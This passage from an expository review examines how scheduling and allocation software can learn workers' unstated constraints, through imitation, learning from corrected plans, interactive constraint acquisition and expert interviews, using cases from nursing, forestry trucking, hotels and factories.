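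These results show that the program had learned to separate decisions that nurses find sensible from ones they don't. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because some of the bad advice was impossible to carry out, such as using an occupied bed, and nurses could reject it without subtle judgment. The experiment also did not measure whether patients would have been better off.

One reason for rejecting good advice was a constraint missing from the program. Only one room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment. The developers didn't know this when the test began, and the program's features didn't include it, so the program sometimes recommended a less suitable room for a patient with a heart condition. More than 3,000 expert decisions had not revealed the gap, but the nurses could explain it once they took part in the test. Because the test was a simulation, the constraint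 was found before anyone had to follow the program's advice.

### Missing reasons and copied habits

Where good records exist, imitation can produce a usable plan before launch, and the plan may obey constraints that nobody at the company could name. But many workplaces lack such records. A hotel that used paper lists may know which rooms each housekeeper cleaned but not in what order. If an allocator is already in use, as at Amazon, the records partly reflect its instructions.

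The plan also doesn't include the worker's reasons for it. If a shop changes its opening hours or a hotel replaces its slow lift, software that copies old plans will keep working around a problem that no longer exists, and nobody will know which part of the model to change. For the same reason, a constraint that the software obeys doesn't count as found under the measure $R$ until somebody identifies it.

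Software that imitates workers also copies their bad habits. Occasional slips do little damage because random errors tend to cancel out. Gombolay and colleagues trained their program on an artificial scheduler that chose a task at random 20% of the time, and it still made the right decision at least 90% of the time after 15 schedules. But the software cannot distinguish a bad habit that most workers share from expertise. A program that perfectly copied the Shanghai couriers would get a perfect score for similarity, but its routes would be as slow as theirs.

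Late deliveries in the Amazon data are a smaller example. On the 1,107 routes, the drivers' tours missed 647 delivery windows. Cook and colleagues could make their program respect the windows, but adding this requirement to their full set of rules worsened the score from 0.020 to 0.021, so they left it out. Drivers may have had good reasons for some of the misses, such as knowing that a customer was out, but copying them improved the score whether or not the reasons were good.

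One remedy is to copy only the work that turned out well. In another experiment, Gombolay and colleagues used a computer game about defending a ship from missiles, and trained the program only on games in which the player had stopped every missile. It beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios. Success is easy to recognize in such a game, but a delivery company would have to decide what counts as a good day. Even then, labeling the whole day as good wouldn't show which of the driver's choices to copy.

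Giving the copied plan to a solver to improve can also make it worse. If the objective leaves out something that matters, the solver may remove the part of the plan in which workers had allowed for it. Gombolay and colleagues used this method on the missile game, where the objective was well defined, and found optimal plans up to 9.5 times faster on average than with the solver alone.

Learned costs could still help a company decide what to ask its drivers. In the three-stop example, the learned costs of A–B and A–C differed from the travel times, so a dispatcher could show the driver both routes and ask what is wrong with going straight from A to B. The driver could explain that the shop opens at ten. The modeller could then enter the opening time as a constraint and restore the original travel times.

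## Learning missing constraints from corrected plans

If a company keeps both the route the allocator proposed and the route the driver took, it can see what the driver or dispatcher changed. A repeated change may point to a constraint that the model lacks. Classic inverse optimization infers only costs, so it can't add that constraint. According to *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026), it is likely to have difficulty explaining a planner's choices when the planner follows a rule that isn't in the model. Some recent versions also learn which plans are feasible, but Bouscary and colleagues point out that these versions have difficulty with corrections that require new variables.

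A single correction rarely identifies the rule behind it. In the motor example from Bouscary and colleagues, the model proposes three machines and no motors, and the user changes this to two of each. Perhaps every machine needs a motor, but the user would make the same correction if the factory had to produce at least two motors, or could assemble at most two machines. These explanations lead to different plans on other days. If both capacity limits doubled, the best plan would have four machines if each needs a motor, five if the only rule is a minimum of two motors, and two if there is a cap on machines. Learning from corrections therefore takes many pairs of proposed and corrected plans, and an assumption about what kind of rule to look for.

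### Regression and decision trees

A software company may sell the same planning model to many customers who each have their own rules, and adapting the model by hand is slow and expensive. Hewitt and Frejinger (2020) address this problem in *Data-driven optimization model customization* with a framework that tries to learn each customer's rules from the plans the model proposed and the plans the customer carried out.

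It starts with the general model and trains a predictor for each entry in the plan, such as whether a certain nurse works on Monday night. Given a proposed plan $x$, the predictor $f_i(x)$ estimates what entry $i$ will be after the planners have made their corrections. The framework then adds the predictions to the objective:

$$\min_{x \in F} \; c(x) + \lambda \sum_i \left| x_i - f_i(x) \right|.$$

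If the predictor forecasts that planners will not change a plan, the sum is zero and the plan incurs no penalty. The solver therefore looks for a low-cost plan that should need little correction, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much the cost can rise to reduce the predicted corrections.

Hewitt and Frejinger used linear regression, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the entries in the plan, and tested it on synthetic data. A weighted sum can express the rule that a container should hold at least as much of one product as of another. It is less suited to conditional rules, such as a ban on day shifts after a night shift.

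In *Learning and modeling implicit constraints in optimization models through decision trees*, Bayani, Adulyasak and Rousseau (2024) therefore replaced the regression with decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction based on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the plan, such as whether the nurse works on Monday night. To test the trees, the researchers invented hidden rules and altered the model's plans to obey them.

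In one test, seven nurses had to cover 12 days, and the hidden rule banned morning and afternoon shifts after a night shift. When the model treated overstaffing and understaffing as equally bad, only 7% of its rosters obeyed the rule. Both regression and trees raised this to 100%, but regression did so by staffing shifts much less accurately. The average roster needed about 54 shifts. Regression left almost 25 more shifts over- or understaffed than a model that had been given the rule, while the trees left no more than that model. Part of the difference may be due to Bayani and colleagues stopping the solver after ten minutes. Some regression problems needed longer, and each tree problem took less than 20 seconds.

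Trees did worse on the problem of loading a container with products that could be divided. When six hidden rules each required at least as much of one product as of another, plans made with the best form of regression obeyed all six in every test. Plans made with trees did so in only 24% of tests, the same as with no learning. The best predictor therefore depends on the form of the rule, which a company doesn't know while it is still looking for the rule.

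### Log trucks in Canada

Planners at a Canadian forestry company spend one to two hours a day adjusting the routes that software proposes for log trucks. About 110 trucks carry wood from more than 900 forest blocks to 50 mills. In *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) used 48 months of the company's data to develop a method that doesn't require anyone to choose a predictor in advance. They took 192 weekly instances from the data, using 150 to train the predictors and 20 later ones to test the results.

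Each entry in the plan is 1 if a given truck makes a given trip on a given day, and 0 otherwise. The predictors estimate how likely each trip is to appear in the executed plan, and the objective has the same kind of penalty as Hewitt and Frejinger's.

An invented example shows the effect of the weight $\lambda$. Suppose a truck can collect a load from a near block at a cost of 100 or from a far block at 130, and planners always replace the near block with the far one. A good predictor gives the near trip a 0.1 probability of appearing in the executed plan and the far trip 0.9. Choosing the near block then adds a penalty of $0.9\lambda + 0.9\lambda = 1.8\lambda$, while choosing the far block adds only $0.2\lambda$. The solver chooses the far block once the $1.6\lambda$ difference exceeds the 30 saved by the near one, which requires $\lambda$ above about 19. With a predictor barely better than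 a coin toss, which gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the solver chooses the far block once $\lambda$ exceeds 150.

A high enough weight can therefore enforce a rule that the predictor has hardly learned. But the solver then also avoids harmless trips that the predictor wrongly rates as unlikely, which makes the plan more expensive.

Abdellaoui and colleagues trained a linear regression, a decision tree and a graph neural network. The network's prediction for a trip also depends on other trips by the same truck on the same day that start or end at the same place. For each trip, the solver uses whichever prediction is furthest from 0.5. If the regression gives 0.55, the tree 0.30 and the network 0.92, the solver uses 0.92.

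The table shows how much more the plans cost, on average, than plans from a model that had been given the rules.

| Hidden rule | Regression | Tree | Neural network | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain trucks cannot visit a certain block | 0.63% | 0.68% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| A certain home base cannot send trucks to certain blocks | 0.61% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.15% |
| A group of trucks cannot visit two groups of blocks on the same day | 3.39% | 4.11% | 3.39% | 1.33% |
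| Certain mills cannot receive deliveries after a certain time | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Only one of two groups of mills can receive deliveries in the morning | 0.43% | 0.77% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| All five rules together | 2.44% | 1.82% | 2.34% | 1.64% |

Every version obeyed the rules in all the test weeks, so their plans differ only in cost. The combined version was the cheapest or tied for cheapest in each row, but it took longer to solve, averaging 17.4 minutes with all five rules, compared with 10.2 minutes for the original model. The combined version's lead over the tree in the last row is only 0.18 percentage points. That is an average over 20 weeks with no measure of how much the weeks varied, so the lead may be due to chance.

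The most confident predictor is also not always the most accurate. For the first rule, the solver relied almost entirely on the tree and the regression, although the network gave much cheaper plans when each predictor was used alone. Abdellaoui and colleagues offer a proof that the combination can never do worse than the best single predictor. But the proof relies on using one predictor for every trip, which their selection rule allows only if that predictor is the most confident about every trip. The case for combining the predictors therefore rests on the experiments.

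### Rules the planners had already named

This study used real trucks, mills and weeks, but not the planners' real corrections. The company's planners adjusted plans continuously and didn't always record their changes. Some changes followed standing rules, while others were reactions to a closed road, a broken truck or a shift in demand. Abdellaoui and colleagues concluded that they couldn't train the predictors on this mixture.

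Instead, they asked the planners which kinds of rules they applied most often and wrote five of them as formulas. For each week, a solver then found the cheapest plan that obeyed the chosen rule and changed only a limited number of trips from the original plan. The planners found these artificial plans, which replaced the executed ones, realistic. But the plans are much more consistent than real corrections because they always follow the rule at the lowest possible cost, whereas a planner in a hurry may fix one route without noticing a cheaper change elsewhere.

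The perfect compliance in the tests is also weak evidence that the predictors had learned the rules. The researchers say it was "guaranteed by the penalty mechanism", as in the example with the two forest blocks. The study shows that software can relearn a rule somebody has already stated, from data in which nothing else disturbs the pattern, but not that it can discover a rule nobody has mentioned. For the five rules in the table, asking the planners and entering their answers worked better than learning from corrections, because the costs in the table are measured against a model built that way.

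Setting the weight raises a similar problem. Abdellaoui and colleagues recommend trying several values on past weeks and keeping the smallest one that achieves a target level of compliance, such as 95%. But a company can't measure compliance with a rule it doesn't know. It could instead count the changes planners still make to the new plans, but that count would again include changes caused by closures and breakdowns. Checking whether a change recurs and whether several planners make it, as with drivers' deviations, would help to separate these from changes that reflect a missing rule. Abdellaoui and colleagues are preparing a pilot at the forestry company, which should show whether the method reduces the time planners spend correcting plans.

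Bouscary and colleagues gave the regression and tree methods a harder test, using their 38 flawed models with 128 training examples for each. Neither method recovered any of the intended models, though the standard was strict: a method had to come within 1% of the best possible value in all 256 test cases. As the researchers raised the penalty weight from 1 to 256, the share of the regression method's plans that met all the intended constraints rose from 51% to 62%, but the share that also came within 1% of the best value fell from 13% to 1%. The tree method showed the same pattern. The penalty pulled plans towards what planners typically did, rather than finding the rule and the best plan that obeys it. Bouscary and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, and their corrections were also simulated.

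Their method has the advantage of producing constraints people can read. In one case, the hidden rule was that employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day. The solver searched for an inequality that every corrected plan satisfied and some rejected plans broke, and found one that kept the two apart on day 7. A language model then extended it to every day, which matched the hidden rule. A manager could ask employees 3 and 5 whether the rule is real and still needed, whereas regression coefficients for hundreds of shifts would be harder to turn into such specific questions.

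All these methods need an allocator that already proposes plans, although a shadow run would be enough. They can learn only what the person correcting the plans knows. If a planner has never heard that a forest road is too narrow for two trucks to pass, the corrected plans won't reflect it, even if every driver knows.

### Questions about partial plans

Constraint acquisition can begin before an allocator has produced any plans. In the interactive form, software shows a person an invented plan and asks whether it is acceptable. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes QuAcq, which also asks about parts of plans. The person only has to answer "yes" or "no", not state the rule. This suits the kind of knowledge Polanyi described, such as a witness's ability to recognize a face they can't describe.

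The developer first specifies the tasks, the workers and the kinds of constraint to consider. The software uses these to list every candidate constraint. It then builds a plan that obeys every constraint it has learned so far but breaks at least one candidate. If the person accepts the plan, the software removes every candidate that the plan broke. If the person rejects it, the software has them judge smaller parts of the plan until it finds which tasks conflict and which candidate explains the conflict. It stops when it can't build another plan that would provide new information.

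Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide tasks A, B and C between them. Tasks A and B take place at the same time, so they need different workers, but this constraint is missing from the software. The software has two candidate constraints for each pair of tasks, "same worker" and "different workers", which makes six in total.

| Question | A | B | C | Answer | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
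| 1 | Ana | Ana | Ana | No | Looks for a pair that needs different workers |
| 2 | Ana | Ana | not shown | No | Learns that A and B need different workers |
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Ana | Yes | Strikes out "different workers" for A and C, and "same worker" for B and C |
| 4 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Yes | Strikes out "same worker" for A and C, and "different workers" for B and C |

After the second answer, the software also drops "same worker" for A and B, because it has settled that pair. Four questions are enough to find the rule and eliminate everything else on the list.

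A "yes" to part of a plan means only that nothing shown breaks a rule. The person doesn't have to work out whether the remaining tasks would fit, which would be much harder in a large roster. The software should make this clear, because a dispatcher used to judging whole days might reject a partial plan for leaving too little time for the rest.

### Constraints outside the list

Now suppose Ben also has no key to the room where task C takes place. None of the six candidates rules out a particular worker for a particular task. The first three answers stay the same, but the person now rejects the fourth plan because it gives C to Ben. The software asks about A and C alone, with A assigned to Ana and C to Ben, and the person says no again. The only remaining candidate that explains this is that A and C need the same worker, so the software adds that to the model.

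The software then stops, having received a correct answer to every question. Its model allows Ben to do A and C while Ana does B, although Ben can't get into the room for C. It also rules out a plan that would have worked, in which Ben does A and Ana does B and C.

Bessiere and colleagues report that when the true rules weren't on the list, their first version either learned a wrong model or "collapsed", meaning no model fitted the answers. The revised version assumes the list is complete and always returns a model, so developers can no longer learn from a collapse that something is missing.

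Adding six candidates of the form "this worker cannot do this task" would solve the problem with the key, but somebody has to think of that form first. Long lists also slow the software, so the person waits longer between questions. Tsouros, Berden and Guns reduce the wait in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) by starting with a few variables, such as the first tasks in a plan, and adding the others one at a time. Their method worked with lists 50 times longer than those in common use. A developer can then include many kinds of constraint just in case, but the software still can't learn a kind that isn't on the list.

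### The number of questions and the effect of wrong answers

If the software can ask only about complete plans, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. QuAcq can ask about partial plans, so after a rejection, the number of questions it needs to find a broken constraint grows only with the logarithm of the plan's size. In an example with five variables, it needs five questions, including the first, to find the three variables in one broken constraint.

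The total number of questions can still be large. The nurse-rostering benchmark in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) has eight nurses and 42 positions to fill each week, six per day. One rule limits each nurse to one shift per day, so each day's six positions must go to six different nurses. The rule therefore applies to 15 pairs of positions per day, or 105 per week. Software that learned one pair from each rejected plan, at five questions a pair, would ask 525 questions to learn a rule that a head nurse could state in one sentence.

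Better methods need fewer questions. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) describes MultiAcq, an algorithm that finds all the constraints a rejected plan breaks instead of just one. Tsouros and colleagues estimate how likely each candidate constraint is to be true and use those estimates to choose their questions. In their tests, their methods needed up to 60% fewer questions than the best earlier ones. A 60% cut would still leave 210 of the 525 questions, and Tsouros and colleagues name the number of questions as one of the main obstacles to practical use. The number matters less when a machine gives the answers, as in a project Bessiere and colleagues mention, where software learned constraints on a robot's actions by querying a simulator.

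People who have to answer hundreds of similar questions will make mistakes, and QuAcq has no way to recover from them. If the person carelessly accepts the first plan in the example, QuAcq strikes out "different workers" for all three pairs, including A and B. It never reconsiders a candidate it has struck out, so the finished model can give both tasks to Ana. A mistaken "no" can add a rule that doesn't exist. Tsouros and colleagues assume that every answer is correct because, when they wrote, no interactive method could handle wrong ones. Some methods that learn from a fixed set of labelled plans tolerate errors, but according to *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), nobody has clearly defined a realistic use for them.

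Workers may also have no definite answer. A housekeeper shown six heavy rooms in a row might say it depends on who else is working. QuAcq would force her to choose and then treat her choice as a fixed rule. Researchers have begun to study cases where the person can't answer some questions, but a preference that varies from day to day would still be hard to express as a constraint that a plan either meets or breaks.

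Despite these problems, constraint acquisition has an important advantage over learning from corrections because it needs neither past plans nor a working allocator. A hotel could use it before opening, and any constraint it found would count as found before launch. In Bessiere and colleagues' experiments, the software asked fewer questions when it started with more constraints, so it makes sense to enter everything that workers can readily state first and save the yes-or-no questions for what remains.

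## Tests of interviews and observation as ways to draw out expert knowledge

The number of rules workers state before any software asks them questions depends partly on the interviewer's method. Researchers began to measure this in the late 1980s, when companies were building expert systems, programs meant to solve problems as well as a human specialist. The programmers usually knew little about the specialist's field, so they had to get the rules from specialists. *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, by Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, lists judgment and decision making, human factors, cognitive science and expert systems among the fields that have used elicitation methods. Methods that aim to uncover the cues and judgments behind skilled work are called cognitive task analysis.

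### How the methods work

Almost everyone starts with an interview. Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* recommends a structured version, in which the expert takes about ten minutes to outline the task, its possible outcomes and the main rules for choosing between them. The interviewer then goes through the rules one at a time with a small set of fixed questions until the expert has nothing to add. The interviewer asks "Why would you do that?" to turn a remark into a rule, and "Is that always the case?" to find the rule's limits. Suppose a housekeeper says she does the corner suites early. When asked why, she explains that their floors take longest to dry. When asked whether she always does so, she says not on Sundays, when guests in the suites leave late. This gives the modeller a rule and an exception to check.

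In protocol analysis, the expert thinks aloud while doing the task, and the researcher extracts rules from a transcript. A colleague can provide the commentary instead, or the expert can comment on a recording afterwards. Thinking aloud can reveal when and how an expert uses a piece of knowledge, but there is usually time for only a few problems. Thinking aloud can also disrupt the skill being studied. Shadbolt gives the example of a driver who drives worse when consciously monitoring the engine speed, gear and steering wheel position.

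Card sorting is less like experts' normal work. The researcher writes the name of one item on each card, and the expert sorts the cards into piles, labels the piles, then sorts the cards again on a different basis. A geologist in Shadbolt's example sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by properties such as grain size, colour and density. Three of the rocks (dunite, lherzolite and peridotite) went into the same pile every time. If the geologist can tell them apart, he must be using a property he has not yet named, and the researcher can ask about it. The cards can also name tasks, so a hotel could try this with rooms. If a housekeeper always put two rooms in the same pile but would never swap them, that would suggest a condition the housekeeper has not yet named.

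Following a worker through a shift requires the least preparation from the worker. The observer notes each task, what prompted it and what the worker consulted, and saves questions for a quiet moment. *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control* (MacCarthy, 2006) describes a study of factory schedulers by Jackson and others that combined observation with interviews. The researchers questioned the schedulers about particular decisions afterwards and had them check the findings. Observation can catch things workers wouldn't think to mention, such as Dana's habit of ignoring her printed list of hotel sections. But the observer needs to know the job fairly well, because the same action can have different purposes. A dispatcher may phone one driver to ask what is in the van and another to find out whether he would put up with an extra job.

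### The critical decision method on a refused assignment

The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed, bases the interview on one real incident instead of general questions. The expert recounts a case that required a difficult decision, and the interviewer goes back through it three times. The interviewer first builds a timeline and marks each point where the expert made a decision, then asks what the expert noticed, knew and considered at each point. On the last pass, the interviewer changes details of the case and asks what the expert would have done. According to Shadbolt, a session can last around two hours.

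In this invented example, a dispatcher at a heating-repair company tells an interviewer that she considers distance, skills and working hours when she assigns jobs. The allocator's model already includes all three. The interviewer then asks about an afternoon in January when she refused the allocator's proposal to send Omar, who was 10 minutes from the customer, and sent Lena, who was 35 minutes away.

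| Pass | Question | Dispatcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | What happened, and when? | At 14:50 a care home reported that it had no hot water. At 14:52 the software proposed Omar. At 14:55 she sent Lena. |
| Cues | What did you notice before you refused? | The address. That building has an old boiler, and its pump often fails. |
| Options | Why not send Omar anyway? | He had no spare pump. He would have found the fault by 15:35 and reached the depot at 16:05, five minutes after it closed. Lena had a pump in her van. |
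| What if | What if the call had come at 11:00? | She would have sent Omar. |
| What if | What if the customer had been an office? | She would have sent Omar and let him finish the next morning. |

Without the last two answers, a modeller might have concluded that Omar shouldn't work on old boilers. The answers show that the depot's closing time mattered, and that the dispatcher will accept a second visit for an office but not for a care home. The modeller could therefore make the condition a soft constraint for offices and a hard one for care homes. The model also needs data on what each van carries and what kind of boiler each building has. The modeller can look up the depot's hours and count how often the pump has failed at that address. If it has failed on only one visit in thirty, the dispatcher's cue is less reliable than she thinks.

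### What a single expert leaves out

Experiments at Nottingham University came close to measuring how much an interview misses. They used students, whose teachers could supply a reference set of rules. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews this work, which Shadbolt had helped to carry out. In one experiment from 1987, 32 geology students explained how to identify igneous rocks. Each student either gave a structured interview or thought aloud, and then either sorted cards or worked with the interviewer on a laddered grid, a diagram of how the concepts in a field relate.

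Together the students covered the subject well, but each covered only about 30% of it. Those who thought aloud misidentified very few rocks, so the students must have been relying on knowledge that the sessions didn't bring out. A second experiment with the same design, in which 32 geography students identified glacial features, partly confirmed the result.

The 30% figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring $R$, treating the teachers' rules as the constraints that matter. It may not apply to a housekeeper with 24 years in the job. Shadbolt and colleagues cite evidence that undergraduates approach physics problems differently from advanced doctoral students. Still, the gap between the results from one student and from all 32 is a good reason to interview several workers rather than one.

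How many workers are enough depends on whether they leave out the same things. Suppose each worker mentions 30% of the constraints. If every constraint is equally likely to come up, and workers' omissions are independent, then $n$ workers together mention a share of $1 - 0.7^n$. Now suppose that nobody ever mentions a fifth of the constraints, and that each worker mentions 37.5% of the others, still 30% overall. The share is then $0.8\,(1 - 0.625^n)$, which stays below 80% however many workers take part.

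| Workers questioned | Omissions independent | A fifth of constraints never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |

The two cases look much the same after three interviews, so a company can't tell which one it is in. After ten interviews, new answers have nearly stopped in both cases, but in the second a fifth of the constraints are still missing. More interviews of the same kind won't find them, whether workers can't state them, take them for granted or keep quiet about them.

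### Speed and common sense

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and laddered grids, using eight archaeologists who identified flint tools and eight who identified pottery. Usually nobody can supply a complete list of what an established expert knows, so the Nottingham researchers wrote what the experts told them as "if... then" rules, counted the clauses, and divided the count by the minutes spent on the session and on turning it into rules. Thinking aloud was the least efficient method, despite its popularity. Card sorting and laddered grids did well, and tended to bring out different knowledge than the other two methods did.

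A less efficient method can still produce more knowledge. Suppose a card sort produces 40 clauses in 40 minutes in total, while thinking aloud produces 90 clauses but takes 300 minutes, mostly for the transcript. Thinking aloud then produces more than twice as many clauses, but only 0.3 a minute compared with 1 a minute for the card sort. Shadbolt and colleagues note that thinking aloud did eventually capture a large amount, including knowledge that was hard to get in other ways. The number of clauses a minute is a poor guide for a company that needs to know about one closed depot.

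Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same process, and found that they could build plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. This is a problem for any method that counts rules. Someone who has never cleaned a hotel room could suggest doing the dirtiest rooms first, and that rule would count as much as a housekeeper's warning about the lift.

The experiments were small, with eight experts divided among four pairs of methods, or two for each pair. Some results differed between flints and pottery. In one of the studies with archaeologists, showing them the rules from an earlier session affected how much they produced later, but a study of 24 other experts found no effect.

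Experts' views of the methods are not much help in choosing between them. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues tested a structured interview, a card sort and a version of "twenty questions" on the subject of lighting for industrial inspection. Shadbolt cites this work as showing that an expert's opinion of a method does not indicate its real value. Experts may feel they are doing badly at a card sort when it is yielding as much as an interview.

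Twenty questions seems well suited to allocators, although the test did not involve an allocator. The expert has to ask for the information needed to solve a problem, and the researcher infers rules from the requests. A dispatcher who is given only the addresses on a route and has to decide whether it will work might ask what day it is and which van the driver has. The allocator's database may lack this information.

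### Nurses' early warning signs

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the critical decision method with neonatal intensive care nurses, who watch for necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20–40% of the babies who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello's team interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones at three hospitals, for 90 minutes to two hours each. They asked each nurse for a case in which she had rightly suspected the disease, then for one she had wrongly suspected and one she had missed.

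Nursing textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early from late ones, and said little about changes outside the abdomen. The nurses described a sequence in which one or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them look for more. If two or more of these appeared with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the baby needed attention at once. They also judged each sign against the baby's own history, since almost any of them can have a harmless explanation when it occurs alone.

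The interviews therefore produced usable knowledge that the textbooks lacked, but Militello did not test whether the sequence predicts the disease. She also did not compare the method with a plain interview, which might have produced the same sequence. She found few differences between the highly experienced nurses and the others, and suggested that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. If that holds for other jobs, a company need not limit its interviews to its longest-serving workers.

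Turning the interviews into data involved judgment too. Two people independently coded 24 of the 117 points at which a nurse's view of the situation had changed. Their agreement was about 0.81 for the signs the nurse had noticed but only 0.50 for what she did about them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, observes that the two main publications on the method contain little guidance on how to analyse the answers. Two modellers could take different constraints from the same interview.

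### How schedulers find out about constraints

Archaeologists and nurses judge one object or patient at a time, whereas a scheduler's decision about one job affects the others. *ISIS* (Fox, Allen and colleagues, 1983) describes a scheduler at a steam-turbine blade factory, where the area studied had 100 to 200 orders in progress. It reports that he spent 10–20% of his time scheduling and the rest asking colleagues what else should influence an order's schedule. He sent each proposed schedule to people in every department, and any of them could reply with information that changed it.

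People in every department could object to a plan before anyone carried it out, so the factory's routine in effect included a shadow run. This suggests that nobody there, including the scheduler, knew all the constraints. If an allocator's developers had interviewed only him, they would have learned whatever he remembered of his colleagues' past objections.

Fox and colleagues based the percentages on discussions at a single plant and do not describe timing anyone. Some of the talking may also have had purposes other than learning about constraints. Jackson's schedulers, who worked in several industries, also spent little time generating schedules, but MacCarthy describes them passing on information, chasing materials and trading favours as well as learning about constraints. The broad point still seems sound. Fox and Smith (1984), in *ISIS*, a later article on the same system, call determining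 and satisfying constraints the crux of the scheduling problem.

Many of the constraints at the turbine plant were temporary, such as a broken machine or a missing tool. Software would need daily reports of them, just as it would need daily reports of dirty hotel rooms. Other constraints were preferences whose origin wasn't in the records. A supervisor might prefer one machine to another because of cost or quality, even though no one had the figures to calculate how much the choice was worth. The ISIS software represented such preferences as separate constraints.

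Kenneth McKay looked more closely at what schedulers know. His early field study, *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988), argued that standard theory suits only workshops where conditions hardly change. *Aversion Dynamics* (McKay and Black, 2006) summarizes his later work, including a six-month study of a scheduler referred to as Ralph. About 10% of Ralph's daily decisions dealt with problems he anticipated, and the rest of the plan depended on those decisions.

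McKay and Black give the example of a part that a factory hasn't made for six months. The order is due at the end of the month and takes two days. Ordinary scheduling software would probably start it two days before the deadline. Ralph might start early enough to replace spoiled material and begin again, or run a small batch first to see whether anything went wrong. He reasoned that many things could have changed since the factory last made the part. The software had, or could have had, the date of the last production run, but it had no rule for using that date to schedule the order.

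Some schedulers did no such planning and followed only due dates and machine capacities. According to McKay and Black, such a scheduler might be new, might be under orders to follow fixed rules, or might have given up planning because nobody followed the plans. The schedules look the same in all three cases. Someone who studied only the schedules, or watched only a demoralized expert, could conclude that there was no further knowledge to find.

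### Objections to interviews, and some replies

A worker's explanation may be untrue even when the decision was right. Shadbolt writes that experts in interviews commonly give a valid decision and then a spurious justification for it. The critical decision method doesn't remove this problem, because the expert already knows how the incident ended. The heating dispatcher may have preferred Lena for some other reason and thought of the pump afterwards.

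The method does make such explanations easier to check. The company's records may show whether the dispatcher looked at Omar's stock list before or after she refused him. Her "what if" answers are also predictions that the company can test against her past decisions. If she says she would have sent Omar at 11:00 but has refused similar morning jobs, the depot's closing time can't be the whole explanation. Shadbolt advises always supplementing interviews with other methods, and observation is a natural choice here because it records what people do before they have to account for it.

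Another objection is the time interviews take. Militello's 19 interviews took between 28 and 38 hours in total, not counting transcription and coding, and covered a single disease. One housekeeper in the four-room example loses about as much time to the slow lift in a year. A large hotel could make up the interview time quickly if the interviews revealed a few constraints of that size, but a small firm with three drivers might do better to let them choose their own order.

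The most serious weakness in the evidence is that most tests had little to do with allocation. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the Nottingham tasks involved identification, classification or diagnosis. Research on teaching measures success by how much students learn. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45% when instruction draws on cognitive task analysis instead of current methods. That gain may not carry over to allocation, because a student can use common sense to fill a gap in a lesson, whereas a solver may exploit a gap in its constraints.

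A few examples are closer to allocation. MacCarthy describes a 1990 project in which Duchessi and O'Keefe drew out the knowledge of an experienced planner at a garden-products firm and built a tool that produced realistic, feasible plans. The project shows that interviewing can contribute to a working planning tool, but not what share of the planner's constraints the interviews missed.

### Questioning the people around an allocator

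The evidence favours asking several people, and the turbine plant case suggests choosing them from different jobs. Ten housekeepers may all forget to mention that clean linen arrives at eleven because they are used to planning their mornings around it, while the person who delivers it would probably mention it first. People in the same job can also work differently. Wiers studied four schedulers at a truck manufacturer, in work also covered by MacCarthy's review, and found that their decisions followed different patterns. If two dispatchers disagree about a constraint, the modeller should check whether they handle different areas before deciding that one is wrong.

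Asking about real incidents helps people recall details they would leave out when answering a general question, but incidents are easier to find in some jobs than in others. Shadbolt warns that busy people merge similar events in memory and become confused when asked for a timeline. A housekeeper who cleans 14 rooms a day may not remember last Tuesday's list. A shadow run can help, because each plan a worker rejects is a fresh incident with a recorded time, and the interviewer can ask about it the same day.

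Militello's three kinds of case also adapt well to dispatching. An interviewer could ask a dispatcher to describe a plan she was right to refuse, one she refused unnecessarily, and one she accepted and later regretted. The right refusals are likely to reveal constraints, while the unnecessary ones show where a constraint is too strict. The plans she regretted accepting may reveal conditions that even an experienced dispatcher overlooks, which her corrections would never contain.

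Observation needs to last longer than one shift if some rules apply only rarely. Ralph's test batch made sense for a part the factory hadn't made for months, so someone who followed him for a week might never have seen one. Asking about the last unusual order, or the last time a plan went badly wrong, can cover a much longer period in a few minutes, although people will remember dramatic cases better than ordinary ones.

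## Having workers rank and compare schedules

Shift workers may say in interviews that they want both long hours and the same days every week, but a schedule can't always provide both. The allocator then needs weights that reflect how many hours a worker would give up to keep her usual days. At Suita, the developers tried different weights until staff accepted the rosters. Preference elicitation instead gets the weights from the people who will work the shifts.

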